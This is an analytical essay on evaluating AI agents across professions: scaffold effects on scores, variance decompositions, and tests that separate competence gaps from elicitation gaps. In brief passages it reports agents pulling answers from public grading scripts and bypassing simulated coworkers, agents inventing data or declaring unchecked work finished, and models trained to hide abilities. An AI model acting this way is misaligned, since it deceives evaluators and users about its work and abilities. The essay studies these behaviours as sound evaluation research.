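Building such archives takes a lot of work. They need enough irrelevant pages that the selection does not reveal the answer, and somebody has to decide what a competent professional would have consulted. Finley and colleagues do this on a small scale in the urgent-care task, where seven of the nine PDFs are administrative forms. An archive for a journalist would need far more material, and the testers might not have permission to share copies of it.

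Licensed sources create a similar problem. If a test depends on a market data terminal, outsiders have to buy a subscription or trust the published scores, and the provider may revise its data between two runs. A free source such as CourtListener avoids the fee. Drozdov and colleagues have released their scaffold but only five of their 413 questions, to keep the rest from leaking and contaminating the scores. As a result, nobody else can repeat the full test.

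If an archive is too expensive, testers can use the live web, run all the models within a few days of each other and save every page the agents retrieve. Kim and Huang publish every tool call with its inputs and outputs, so a reader can check whether an agent found a figure or guessed it. Saved pages are less useful for testing a new model, which may search for something that no earlier agent looked up. The testers would then have to go back to the live web, so the new model would work from changed sources on the journalist's task but from the same folder as earlier models on the bookkeeper's.

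## Unequal scaffold tuning between coding and other work

Two agents with the same model, software and web access can get very different scores because their scaffolds differ. One scaffold might show the model a full error message, while another cuts it off after ten lines. A scaffold can also require a written plan before any work starts, retry failed commands, or stop the agent after 50 steps. Developers settle these details largely by trial and error, much of it on programming tasks. If the resulting scaffold suits programming better than legal work, the agent's legal score will understate its model's ability more than its coding score does.

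### How far a scaffold can move a score

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting in a single loop. The second has the model act as a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that reviews the work. The third has the model write a plan without using any tools, then start afresh with that plan. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions for every combination of model and scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 runs finished.

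On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software bug, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. But the bug mainly affected the two scaffolds with a planning stage, which suited Opus better, so 28 is probably closer to the truth.

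Some of the 28-point gap may come from differences in tools, because the ReAct agents had a web browser, while the planning agents had a search tool and a text editor. Chance alone will also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be mostly noise.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from planning on the harder questions. Starace also expected the plan-first scaffold to do best on questions that involve reading files, but it didn't. Evidently, even someone who has studied the scaffolds closely can struggle to guess which one will suit a file-heavy job like bookkeeping.

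The gaps are even larger in coding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. On some, it compares a scaffold built for the benchmark with a generalist scaffold whose tools and prompts stay the same throughout. On 50 software repair tasks, SWE-Agent, a scaffold with its own commands for editing code, beat the generalist scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. The leaderboard's page for a model added later, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, lists 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an equally large drop for GPT-5, from 46% to 12%.

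Malfunctions probably account for part of these gaps, since they can lower scores on one kind of work without affecting another. In three of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Conflicting instructions can have the same effect. One benchmark required agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold required them to write something and set a marker to "false". Some models then lost credit for explaining why they had no answer.

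Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in Codex and 20.7% in Cursor, another coding product, but Sun and colleagues' figures imply that it used about ten times as many tokens (the units in which models process text) in Codex. A lower reasoning setting in Cursor may explain some of this. Cost affects scores when testers set a budget, because an agent in an expensive scaffold will run out of money first on long projects. It might then fail at film editing but still finish customer service tasks within budget.

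### Whether the model matters more

Several studies have tried to work out how much of the difference between agents comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, extends the formula of Ge and colleagues, in which the log-odds of solving a task are the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. Bulut adds a term for the pairing:

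$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \theta_s + \delta_{ms} - \beta_j,$$

where $\delta_{ms}$ is positive if model $m$ and scaffold $s$ work unusually well together. The size of each term's variance shows how much it contributes to differences in ability between agents. Bulut applied the method to public results from two coding benchmarks:

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
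| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs that can separate the terms | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits one model in its own scaffold and gets a high score, the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's. For the next row, Bulut kept only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. That left ten models and ten scaffolds, so the estimates are rough. The model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%, and the scaffold's from 2% to 39%.

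The scaffold effect is large even though its share is only 14%. In those 35 runs, the scaffold term has a standard deviation of about 0.92 in log-odds, so a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent's chance of success on a task from 50% to about 72%. The share is small only because the models differ much more. The full set of submissions runs from October 2023 to September 2026, a period in which models improved greatly.

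This also explains why Zhang, Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiment with three models and three scaffolds, scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models did. They had deliberately picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. Suppose scaffolds have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If the models have a standard deviation of 2, scaffolds account for 20% of the combined variance, but if the models have a standard deviation of 0.5, scaffolds account for 80%. Both findings can therefore be right, and a buyer choosing between the best current models is closer to the second case.

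Sun and colleagues studied the same question across many professions. In an appendix, they report that changing the model within one scaffold, OpenClaw, moved the pass rate by up to 16.8 points, while changing the scaffold moved it by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice among well-engineered scaffolds.

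Their own results weaken this conclusion. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4, which passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw (a simplified version of OpenClaw) and 7.2% in Codex. That is a spread of 13.3 points, almost as wide as the spread across models. The numbers of models and scaffolds are also unequal, and a range tends to widen as more items enter it. If scores follow a bell curve, the range averages about 3.3 standard deviations for twelve items, 2.3 for five and 1.7 for three. Dividing by these numbers gives a fairer comparison:

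| Held fixed | Varied | Pass rates | Range | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 12 models | 4.3–21.1% | 16.8 points | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 scaffolds | 19.1–24.0% | 4.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 scaffolds | 12.8–20.4% | 7.6 points | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 scaffolds | 7.2–20.5% | 13.3 points | 7.9 points |

(Sun and colleagues used three scaffolds for Opus 4.7, but their main results include five.) Models vary about twice as much as scaffolds if GPT-5.4 is excluded, and nearly the same amount if it is included. These are crude estimates from a few runs, but they don't support a factor of three.

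The Codex result for GPT-5.4 may be a mistake in the setup. On the 38 hardest tasks, the agent earned no partial credit in Codex, compared with an average of 7.3% in OpenClaw, even though OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and Codex. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for this version of the suite doesn't include the run. Even without it, GPT-5.4 did 8.7 points worse in ALE-Claw than in OpenClaw. Sun and colleagues made ALE-Claw by removing features that a single test task doesn't need, such as scheduled prompts and plug-ins, and rewriting the main loop in another programming language. But GPT-5.5, also an OpenAI model, and Opus 4.7 both did slightly better in the simplified version.

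These gaps are large compared with the differences at the top of the current ranking. Snorkel AI's latest list for version 1.1 of the suite has GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%, which puts the three about one task apart. Most entries on the fuller Snorkel AI leaderboard for that version ran in their developer's own scaffold, so it offers little evidence about scaffolds. Only one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, is listed with two scaffolds, and it scored 29.5% in both Codex and Claude Code. Leading coding scaffolds may be becoming interchangeable, but one model is weak evidence for that.

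### Whether a scaffold favors some professions

As with tools, a scaffold distorts a comparison between professions when it helps more in one field than in the other. None of these variance shares settles such a comparison. Someone who asks whether a model is better at coding or at law is comparing the same model in both fields, so differences between models are irrelevant.

To see this in Bulut's formula, add two terms: $\kappa_{mp}$ for how well model $m$ knows profession $p$, and $\lambda_{sp}$ for how well scaffold $s$ suits that profession. If one model works in one scaffold on equally hard tasks from professions $a$ and $b$, everything else cancels, and the difference in log-odds is

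$$(\kappa_{ma} - \kappa_{mb}) + (\lambda_{sa} - \lambda_{sb}).$$

The first bracket is the competence gap, and the second is the distortion from the scaffold. Bulut's data come from coding benchmarks, so they can't be used to estimate how a scaffold's effect differs between coding and law. Sun and colleagues cover many professions, but their appendix compares overall pass rates, in which gains in some professions can cancel losses in others. If a scaffold raised coding scores by 10 points and lowered legal scores by 10, the average of the two would stay the same, but the difference between them would shift by 20 points.

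Few experiments report results by both scaffold and kind of work. The leaderboard page for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the most useful sources, because it covers one model in several scaffolds on several benchmarks:

| Scaffold | Software repair | Reproducing published research results | General assistant questions (GAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 34% | 33% | 75% |
| Built for the kind of task | 68% | 38% | 31% |
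| Claude Code | not listed | 62% | not listed |

With the generalist scaffold, the model scores more than twice as high on general questions as on software repair. With scaffolds built for each kind of task, it scores more than twice as high on software repair as on general questions. No rescaling of the scores could remove this reversal. With the best scaffold for each, the scores are 68% and 75%, so most of the difference disappears. These results show that a tester can reverse the apparent order of a model's strengths by choosing different scaffolds. They don't measure how good the model is at each kind of work, because the benchmarks aren't equally hard and GAIA doesn't represent any one profession.

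A scaffold's stated purpose also doesn't reliably predict how well it will perform. On GAIA, the scaffold built for research questions scored 44 points lower than the generalist one. When the task was reproducing research, Claude Code, a product for programmers, beat the scaffold designed for that task by 24 points with one model. This may not be surprising, since the task involves a lot of code, but Claude Opus 4.1 did better in the specially designed scaffold, scoring 51% there and, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, 42% in Claude Code.

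Agents' Last Exam offers a rougher comparison. One group of 67 tasks contains work that current agents can partly do, and another group of 55 is meant to cover every subfield. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.7 in five scaffolds on both groups:

| Scaffold | 67 near-term tasks | 55 tasks across all subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Droid | 29.1% | 3.6% |
| ALE-Claw | 28.4% | 18.2% |
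| OpenClaw | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Code | 22.4% | 12.7% |

Cursor and Droid performed almost equally on the near-term tasks, but on the broader set Cursor passed eleven tasks and Droid only two. The Droid runs took about three hours in total, compared with 12 to 30 hours in the other scaffolds, so many of them probably ended early. Testing the two scaffolds only on the near-term tasks would not have revealed this gap. Since the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty as well as subject, it isn't clear that the wider range of subjects caused it. But a scaffold that tends to stop early will lower scores most in professions with long tasks.

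Coding scaffolds can also work well outside coding. On the financial modeling tasks of MBABench, OpenAI's Astra passed twice as many tasks in Codex as in ChatGPT. A scaffold that is good at running scripts, editing files and recovering from errors has much of what it needs to build a spreadsheet. We expect it to help less with work that depends on looking at pictures, listening to recordings or reading long documents closely. Coding scaffolds may therefore help with accounting and statistics but not with film editing, and only partly with legal work. This is a plausible guess, but testing it would require running the same set of scaffolds in each of these fields.

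### Why coding gets more attention

Scaffolds may well favor coding, because so much work on agents focuses on it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations and finds that agent development concentrates on programming. Of the 55 subfields that Sun and colleagues use, SWE-bench covered five and an earlier version of Terminal-Bench covered six. Sixteen major benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of the subfields.

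Developers tune scaffolds against benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list several cases, nearly all on coding benchmarks, in which developers improved only the scaffold and kept the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, changes to the prompt and to how the agent handled intermediate steps and checked results raised one score from 52.8% to 66.5%. In another case, an automated search for better scaffold designs raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

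This kind of search is easier in coding because a computer can test the results. Trying 20 versions of a scaffold on 100 tasks means grading 2,000 results, which automatic tests can do cheaply overnight. In GDPval, an expert takes over an hour on average to compare deliverables. At that rate, the same search would take one expert about a year of full-time work. A developer working on a scaffold for legal memos will probably try far fewer versions, or use an AI judge and accept its mistakes.

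The imbalance may be shrinking. Snorkel AI now publishes results for suites on legal work, insurance underwriting, manufacturing and revenue operations, and developers can tune scaffolds against those too. But for suites that span many occupations, testers still most often choose scaffolds like Codex and Claude Code, which began as tools for programmers.

The same concentration also affects how developers train models. If models get more practice with tools in coding, as Sun and colleagues suspect, a model may really be a better programmer than lawyer. That would be a competence gap, which the scores should reflect. A scaffold tuned for coding creates an elicitation gap instead, because a better legal scaffold would raise the legal score without changing the model.

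Running the same model in a second scaffold helps to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. In an invented example, a model scores 65% in coding and 43% in law in a scaffold tuned for coding, but 50% and 40% in a plain one. The tuned scaffold adds 15 points in coding and only 3 in law, so it accounts for 12 points of the 22-point difference. The other 10 points remain in the plain scaffold and could come from the model's training or from something else the two scaffolds share, such as the lack of a case-law database.

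The distinction is less clear when a developer builds the model and the scaffold together. A model may have been trained so much on its developer's own commands that it handles unfamiliar ones badly. On a web navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Differences in training could explain this, although neither scaffold belongs to either company. A developer's own scaffold is also not always the best one for its models, since Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code than in Cursor, ALE-Claw or OpenClaw.

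Developers also change scaffolds without renaming them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces an update to Codex along with the new model. If a leaderboard then lists both an old and a new model as running in "Codex", a reader may credit the whole improvement to the model. As with the upgrade to the Remote Labor Index, only running the old model in the new scaffold can show how much the scaffold contributed. If the update mainly helps with coding, it will also widen the apparent gap between coding and other professions.

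### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

One remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold, as GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, does. The original GDPval ran OpenAI's models and Claude in different setups, so if Claude did relatively well in one occupation and GPT-5 in another, the cause might have been the models or the products around them. A common scaffold removes the differences between products, takes less work to maintain, and lets outsiders repeat the test if they have access to the scaffold.

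But a common scaffold can suit one model better than another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an extreme example from a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and have to work out their goals. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry its own notes from step to step. It scored 99.9%, at a lower effort setting and total cost, in a scaffold that was adapted to its provider and also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The test isn't professional work, but long professional projects also require an agent to remember what it has already figured out. A common scaffold that discards a model's reasoning could therefore lower its scores most in professions with such projects, like architecture, and hardly at all in customer service.

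Like identical tools, a common scaffold does not equalize the elicitation gaps across professions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a common scaffold a valid way to compare models, but stress that the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold. A ranking of professions made with a common scaffold also holds only for that scaffold.

GDPval-AA also scores models with Elo ratings, which are based on how often one model's work beats another's. If the common scaffold is equally bad at architecture for every model, their ratings in that field can stay the same even though all of their drawings are poor. The ratings can be used to compare models within architecture, but not to tell whether a model is better at accounting than at architecture, unless the professionals' own work is included in the comparisons as a fixed standard.

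The other remedy is to use the best available scaffold for each model. Snorkel AI's leaderboard comes close to this, since most models run in the product their developer built for them. The scores are closer to what each model can do and to what customers get, but they also partly measure how much each developer spends on its scaffold, so a small laboratory with a good model and a mediocre scaffold will look worse than it should.

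To meet the standard of adequate tools, a comparison between professions has to use the best scaffold for each model *in each profession*, which means trying several in each. A developer's main product may be the best scaffold overall because it is excellent at coding, while a different one would do better in law.

Even then, choosing the best result introduces another bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose that all scaffolds are equally good and that chance moves each measured score by about 5 points. The best of five scores will be almost 6 points too high on average, and the best of two about 3 points too high. If testers try five scaffolds in coding and two in law, coding gains about 3 points from chance alone. They can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. That requires many tasks per profession,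 which is easy in coding but hard in a suite with five tasks per occupation.

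## Tests that separate a competence gap from an elicitation gap

An agent's score is a minimum for what its model can do. If an agent completes 60% of a set of accounting tasks without leaked answers or a lenient grader, then apart from sampling error the model can complete at least 60% of such tasks, and it might complete more with a better setup. If the same model scores 20% in architecture, that score is also a minimum. The model's true level could be anywhere from 60% to 100% in accounting and from 20% to 100% in architecture, so the competence gap could be anything from 80 points in accounting's favor to 40 points in architecture's favor.

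If the grader is lenient, a score may not even be a lower bound on the agent's competence. In the trade-records test that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repaired, the original grader gave a set of invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score it gave the correct records.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. To show that a model lacks a capability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all. The five tests below therefore can't prove that a competence gap exists, but each can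 make one more or less plausible.

### Two models with the same weak fields

In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 over several scaffolds and broke them down by field. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment (roughly 55–85%). Business and law came next at about 50–55%, and education was last at below 25%. Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. Models may be less able in some fields, and training may have given them much more practice with tools in fields close to programming.

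Both explanations place the problem in the model and would amount to competence gaps. But the profile could also come from the tools or the tasks. All the agents controlled the screen through the same 14 desktop tools, and if those suited education badly, both models would score lower there. Both models also attempted the same tasks. The public set has about 150 tasks across 13 fields, or roughly a dozen per field, and a dozen unusually hard education tasks would lower both scores. Because both models show the same pattern, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them, but this is weak evidence about the cause.

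### Comparing the gain from better tools

The most direct test runs the same model on the same tasks with two sets of tools, in both professions, and compares the gains. Take the invented model that scored 60% in accounting and 20% in architecture. Testers give it good software for both kinds of work and rerun 100 tasks in each profession:

| | General tools | Suitable tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
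| Accounting | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Architecture | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Difference | 40 points | 17 points | 23 points |

Unequal tools explain 23 points, the difference between the two gains. The remaining 17 points might shrink with even better tools.

Chance affects these numbers too. Since the agent attempts each task with both tool sets, the sampling error depends on how many outcomes change. If $g$ of $n$ tasks go from failure to success and $l$ go from success to failure, the standard error of the gain is approximately

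$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n}-\left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Suppose the accounting gain comes from 8 new successes and 6 new failures, and the architecture gain from 29 new successes and 4 new failures. The gains then have standard errors of 3.7 and 5.2 points, and their difference has a standard error of 6.4 points. The 95% interval for the 23-point difference runs from about 10 to 36 points, so the difference is probably real. The remaining 17-point gap is less certain, at plus or minus 14 points.

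With only five tasks per profession, as in the public part of GDPval, the 23-point difference would have a margin of error of about 56 points either way, making the test useless. A margin of 5 points would require about 630 tasks per profession. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones, because attempts at the same task are not independent. Starace accounts for this when estimating the error by resampling whole questions, each with all its attempts.

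The conclusion also holds in log-odds, where the gains are 0.08 in accounting and 1.19 in architecture.

A second model makes the test more informative. If it also gains about 25 points in architecture, the general tools are probably bad for architecture whichever model uses them. If it scores 45% with the general tools, the tasks are feasible without special software, and the first model's low score more likely reflects a weakness in that model. Public leaderboards rarely allow this comparison because, as Bulut found for coding, most models appear with only one scaffold.

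Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Is Bash All You Need?*. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five tool sets on two suites, APEX-Agents and TheAgentCompany. APEX-Agents contains banking, consulting and legal tasks. In TheAgentCompany, agents work at a simulated software company and message simulated coworkers. The most useful comparison is between *typed tools*, which are separate commands for actions like reading a spreadsheet, and a general command line, or *shell*.

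With the shell alone, scores were 24.6 points higher than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% interval 20.6 to 29.0) but only 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). Within the suites, the choice of tools mattered most in software engineering and least in corporate law. Better tools widened the difference between fields in this case, as the average scores on the two suites were about 5 points apart with typed tools and about 22 points apart with the shell. The suites score work differently, so only the change in that gap is meaningful. Brand and Burnham had correctly expected models to do better on APEX-Agents with a coding setup, but the improvement was modest.

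A gain can have causes other than elicitation. While developing the experiment, Mak and colleagues noticed that agents with a shell sometimes took answers from the suite's public grading scripts, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. They blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs; otherwise the shell would have looked even better for software work than it is. They also wrote the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany. Those tools don't cover everything an agent can reach from a shell, so part of the 24.6 points may reflect gaps in the tool list.

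A small gain from added tools doesn't prove that tools are unimportant either, because the new tools may be bad. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) tests models on building information models, the digital descriptions of buildings that architects and engineers share. Hand-written tools for this job made no significant difference to GLM 4.7 and lowered GLM 4.5 Air's accuracy from 25.7% to 15.4%. GLM 4.5 Air, the weaker model, kept calling the tools without making progress until it ran out of steps. A gain can also be small because another necessary tool is still missing. If an architect agent has neither a CAD program nor a converter for the client's files, supplying just one of them may not help at all.

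Some researchers run the test in reverse and take tools away from a well-equipped agent. *SimuVerity* (2026) does this with Simulink, a program for modeling and simulating engineering systems. With all its tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.46 on ten tasks, one from each of ten engineering fields. When it could still build and compile models but not run simulations, it scored 7.88. The researchers had picked tasks that the agent already did well, so the average loss across engineering work is probably smaller. Another problem, raised in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), is that removing a tool often also removes the agent's view of the state of the system it is working on. Without simulations, the agent in Simulink had no direct evidence of whether a design worked, and a human engineer would probably do badly under that condition too.

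### Raising the effort until scores level off

Testers can keep improving one setup, rather than comparing two, and see where the scores stop rising. They might start with a plain prompt, then describe the tools, tell the agent to check its finished files, and install better software. Each profession should get the same steps and a similar amount of engineering time.

Suppose an agent scores 60%, 61%, 62% and 62% in accounting under four successive setups, and 20%, 31%, 39% and 45% in architecture. The accounting score has leveled off, but the architecture score still rose 6 points at the last step. The testers should keep improving the architecture setup before they report a 17-point competence gap. If the architecture score stayed at 45% after several more serious attempts to raise it, a competence gap would be much more plausible.

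Stopping elicitation early can hide much of a model's ability. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Elicitation effort is also often uneven. According to Starace, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study and less on the rest, and it treats its results as lower bounds. If testers divided their effort among professions in the same way, the model would appear weak in the professions that received less of it.

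Evaluators can sometimes calculate the most a step could add without running it. Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours. Only 3.8% of runs reached that limit, and those runs scored an average of 20.7 out of 100. Even if all of them had earned full marks with more time, the average across all runs would have risen by only 3 points. Time was therefore a minor constraint overall. It could still matter in particular professions, but Sun and colleagues break the timeouts down only by difficulty and scaffold, not by field.

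The main risk is that scores level off because of the method rather than the model. Greenblatt and colleagues demonstrated this with models they had trained to hide an ability, so they knew how much there was to recover. When they trained these models on answers from a weak model, scores rose but leveled off below the true level, however many answers they added. Trying twenty prompts on an architecture agent that needs a better drawing program would be an equivalent mistake.

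Scores can also stop improving with one kind of change to an agent's setup while other changes may still raise them. Mak and colleagues found that adding typed tools to the shell changed scores by less than a point on both suites, well within the margin of error. More typed tools are therefore an unpromising next step for these two models, but a better prompt or a checking routine might still help.

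Extra help can lower scores. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without *Skills*, folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for a type of work. Skills raised scores by an average of 19.0 points on tasks that came with two or three of them, but by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Short and medium-length guides raised scores by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. These figures compare different tasks, and the tasks with the most material may be harder to help with. Still, testers shouldn't assume that the last and most elaborate setup is the best.

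### Classifying failures from the record of a run

The record of a run contains the agent's actions and the responses it got, so a reader can often see what went wrong. An error message about a missing file converter points to an elicitation gap. If the agent opened the right file in the right program but then applied the wrong building code, that points to a competence gap.

Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code in this way, using language models as readers. OpenAI's Codex went through the log of each failed run and wrote a report on what the agent did right and wrong, with evidence for each claim. GPT-4o then assigned each report to one category. The last column of the table suggests a change to the setup that could reveal whether that type of failure comes from poor elicitation:

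| Type of failure | Share | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% | Name the usual method and software in the prompt |
| Missing knowledge of the field | 25% | Supply a manual or professional standard |
| Incomplete or abandoned work | 17% | Require a check against the brief before submission |
| Wrong output format | 10% | Supply a template |
| Faulty code or calculation | 8% | Require tests of the result |
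| Invented data or results | 6% | Require a source or calculation for each figure |
| Trouble operating graphical software | 4% | Offer the same functions as typed commands |

Sun and colleagues group the first and third rows as failures of approach (47%), and missing knowledge and invented data as failures of understanding (31%). These two groups make up about three quarters of the failures, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowledge of the field rather than execution.

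The study's own definitions don't support this conclusion. The instructions to GPT-4o define a failure of approach as one in which the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan. By that definition, only the 25% in the second row are clearly failures of knowledge. Many of the others could come from habits, like stopping early, that a better prompt might change.

The categories also capture few faults in the setup. The instructions included an "infrastructure" category for timeouts and for tool problems with graphical software. The published breakdown leaves out timeouts, because Sun and colleagues consider them constraints of the environment, and counts trouble with graphical software as a failure of execution. No category covers a missing program or an unsuitable scaffold. Yet Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of the same tasks in Cursor and only 13.2% in Claude Code, so it must have passed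 in Cursor at least 8% of the tasks it failed in Claude Code. Some of those differences may be luck, but the rest are elicitation failures by definition, whatever label GPT-4o gave them.

The rule for missing knowledge is especially broad. GPT-4o had to put a mistake in that category if an expert in the field would have avoided it, and an expert would avoid almost any mistake. In the radiology task, for example, an expert would have looked at all nine X-rays, so the agent's failure to do so fits the rule. But that failure may have been a shortcut rather than a sign of missing knowledge.

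The same problem arises when an agent "did not know the domain software". That could mean several things, and testers can separate them with reruns:

- **It didn't think of using the program.** If naming the program in the prompt is enough, the failure was one of elicitation.
- **It didn't know the commands or menus.** Testers can add the program's manual. If the agent then succeeds, this is also an elicitation failure, because professionals look things up in manuals too.
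- **It couldn't operate the program through the interface provided.** If typed commands solve the problem, the interface was inadequate.
- **It didn't know what to do with the program.** If an agent can operate molding software but can't choose sensible pressures or recognize a bad result, even with the manual, it has a competence gap.

A manual for molding software doesn't break Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against supplying the capability, because it explains where to enter a pressure but not which pressure suits the part. The French dictionary did break the rule, since it contains the answers to the translation task. If the job were to teach people the software, the manual would contain much of the answer, and it might be reasonable to expect the agent to know it already.

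Added material can easily supply the knowledge being tested. *ProSoftArena* (2026) describes an experiment with ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, in which short "knowledge cards" in the prompt raised every tested model's success rate, with larger improvements on the harder tasks. But the cards gave molecular formulas and structural constraints, which are part of what a chemist knows. The improvement is therefore partly evidence that the models lacked chemical knowledge, or at least failed to recall it, rather than that they didn't know the software.

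Failure labels are less reliable than they look. Chen and Arifuzzaman found in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* that the label for submissions in an invalid format covered very different events. In one case, the agent had found the hidden problem in the data but wrapped its answer in an extra layer that the grader couldn't read. The appendix by Sun and colleagues doesn't describe human experts checking the labels. Having two specialists independently classify a sample of the runs would show how far to trust the labels.

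Another test is to classify failures under more than one tool set, as Mak and colleagues did with an AI judge. On APEX-Agents, agents with any of the five tool sets mostly failed by omitting requirements, misapplying professional rules or getting numbers and formats wrong. On TheAgentCompany, agents with typed tools mostly left work incomplete or couldn't reach something they needed, while those with a shell mostly declared the work finished without checking it. Failures that stay the same when the tools change are better evidence of a competence gap, though they could also come from something the setups share, such as an unclear task or an overly strict rubric.

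### Having professionals work in the agent's environment

Accountants and architects could try the agent's tasks on its own computer, with the same files, programs, web restrictions and time limit. Suppose accountants succeed on 90% of tasks in their own offices and 87% in the test environment, while architects fall from 90% to 50%. The environment then lacks something architects need, so the agent's low score in architecture is poor evidence of low competence. The architects could also list what was missing, to help the testers decide what to install.

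If architects working in the test environment do as well as usual, the environment contains what the job requires. The same test would help explain the education scores in Agents' Last Exam. If teachers completed those tasks easily on the test machines, neither missing software nor impossible tasks could explain the models' low scores. The remaining possible explanations would be weak competence and an interface that suits people but not agents.

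This last possibility is the main weakness of the test, because a drawing program that suits an architect may not suit an agent that works mostly in code. Testers could make the conditions more alike by giving the architect only occasional screenshots and a command line, but that would mostly test whether the architect can program.

The opposite error is also possible, because professionals are used to their own software. The 50 participants in *Kolab* (2026), a study of people working with agents, came from 40 occupations and reported using 90 profession-specific programs, not counting Google and Microsoft office products. A standard test machine will have only some of these. An architect who has used Revit for ten years may struggle with FreeCAD for a week, while a model may have read the documentation for both. The architect's poor result would then make the environment look worse for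 the agent than it is. A few days of practice before the test would reduce this bias.

Time is another obstacle, since redoing all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would take about 6,900 hours at the average time that professionals reported. Testers could instead try a few tasks in each profession and concentrate on those where agents score lowest.

A simpler check is to confirm that each task can be solved in the environment at all. Li and colleagues require every SkillsBench task to come with a reference solution that runs in the same container as the agent and passes the same tests. This rules out tasks that are impossible because a file or program is missing. It doesn't show that the setup is reasonable for someone who has to work out the solution, since whoever wrote the reference solution already knew how to solve the task.

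### Supplying the missing skill

The last test gives the agent help with the skill it seems to lack, such as a hint, a worked example in the prompt, or *fine-tuning* (further training on a set of examples). If a little help produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already. If the model still fails after extensive help, a competence gap is more likely.

Hints can separate noticing a problem from knowing how to handle it. Chen and Arifuzzaman built data preparation tasks with hidden traps, such as values in the wrong units or companies missing from a historical list. One version of each task gives only a plain brief, and others hint at a particular trap. An agent that succeeds only with the hint can handle the trap but doesn't notice it. An auditor's job is largely to notice such problems, so the hint would give away part of the work.

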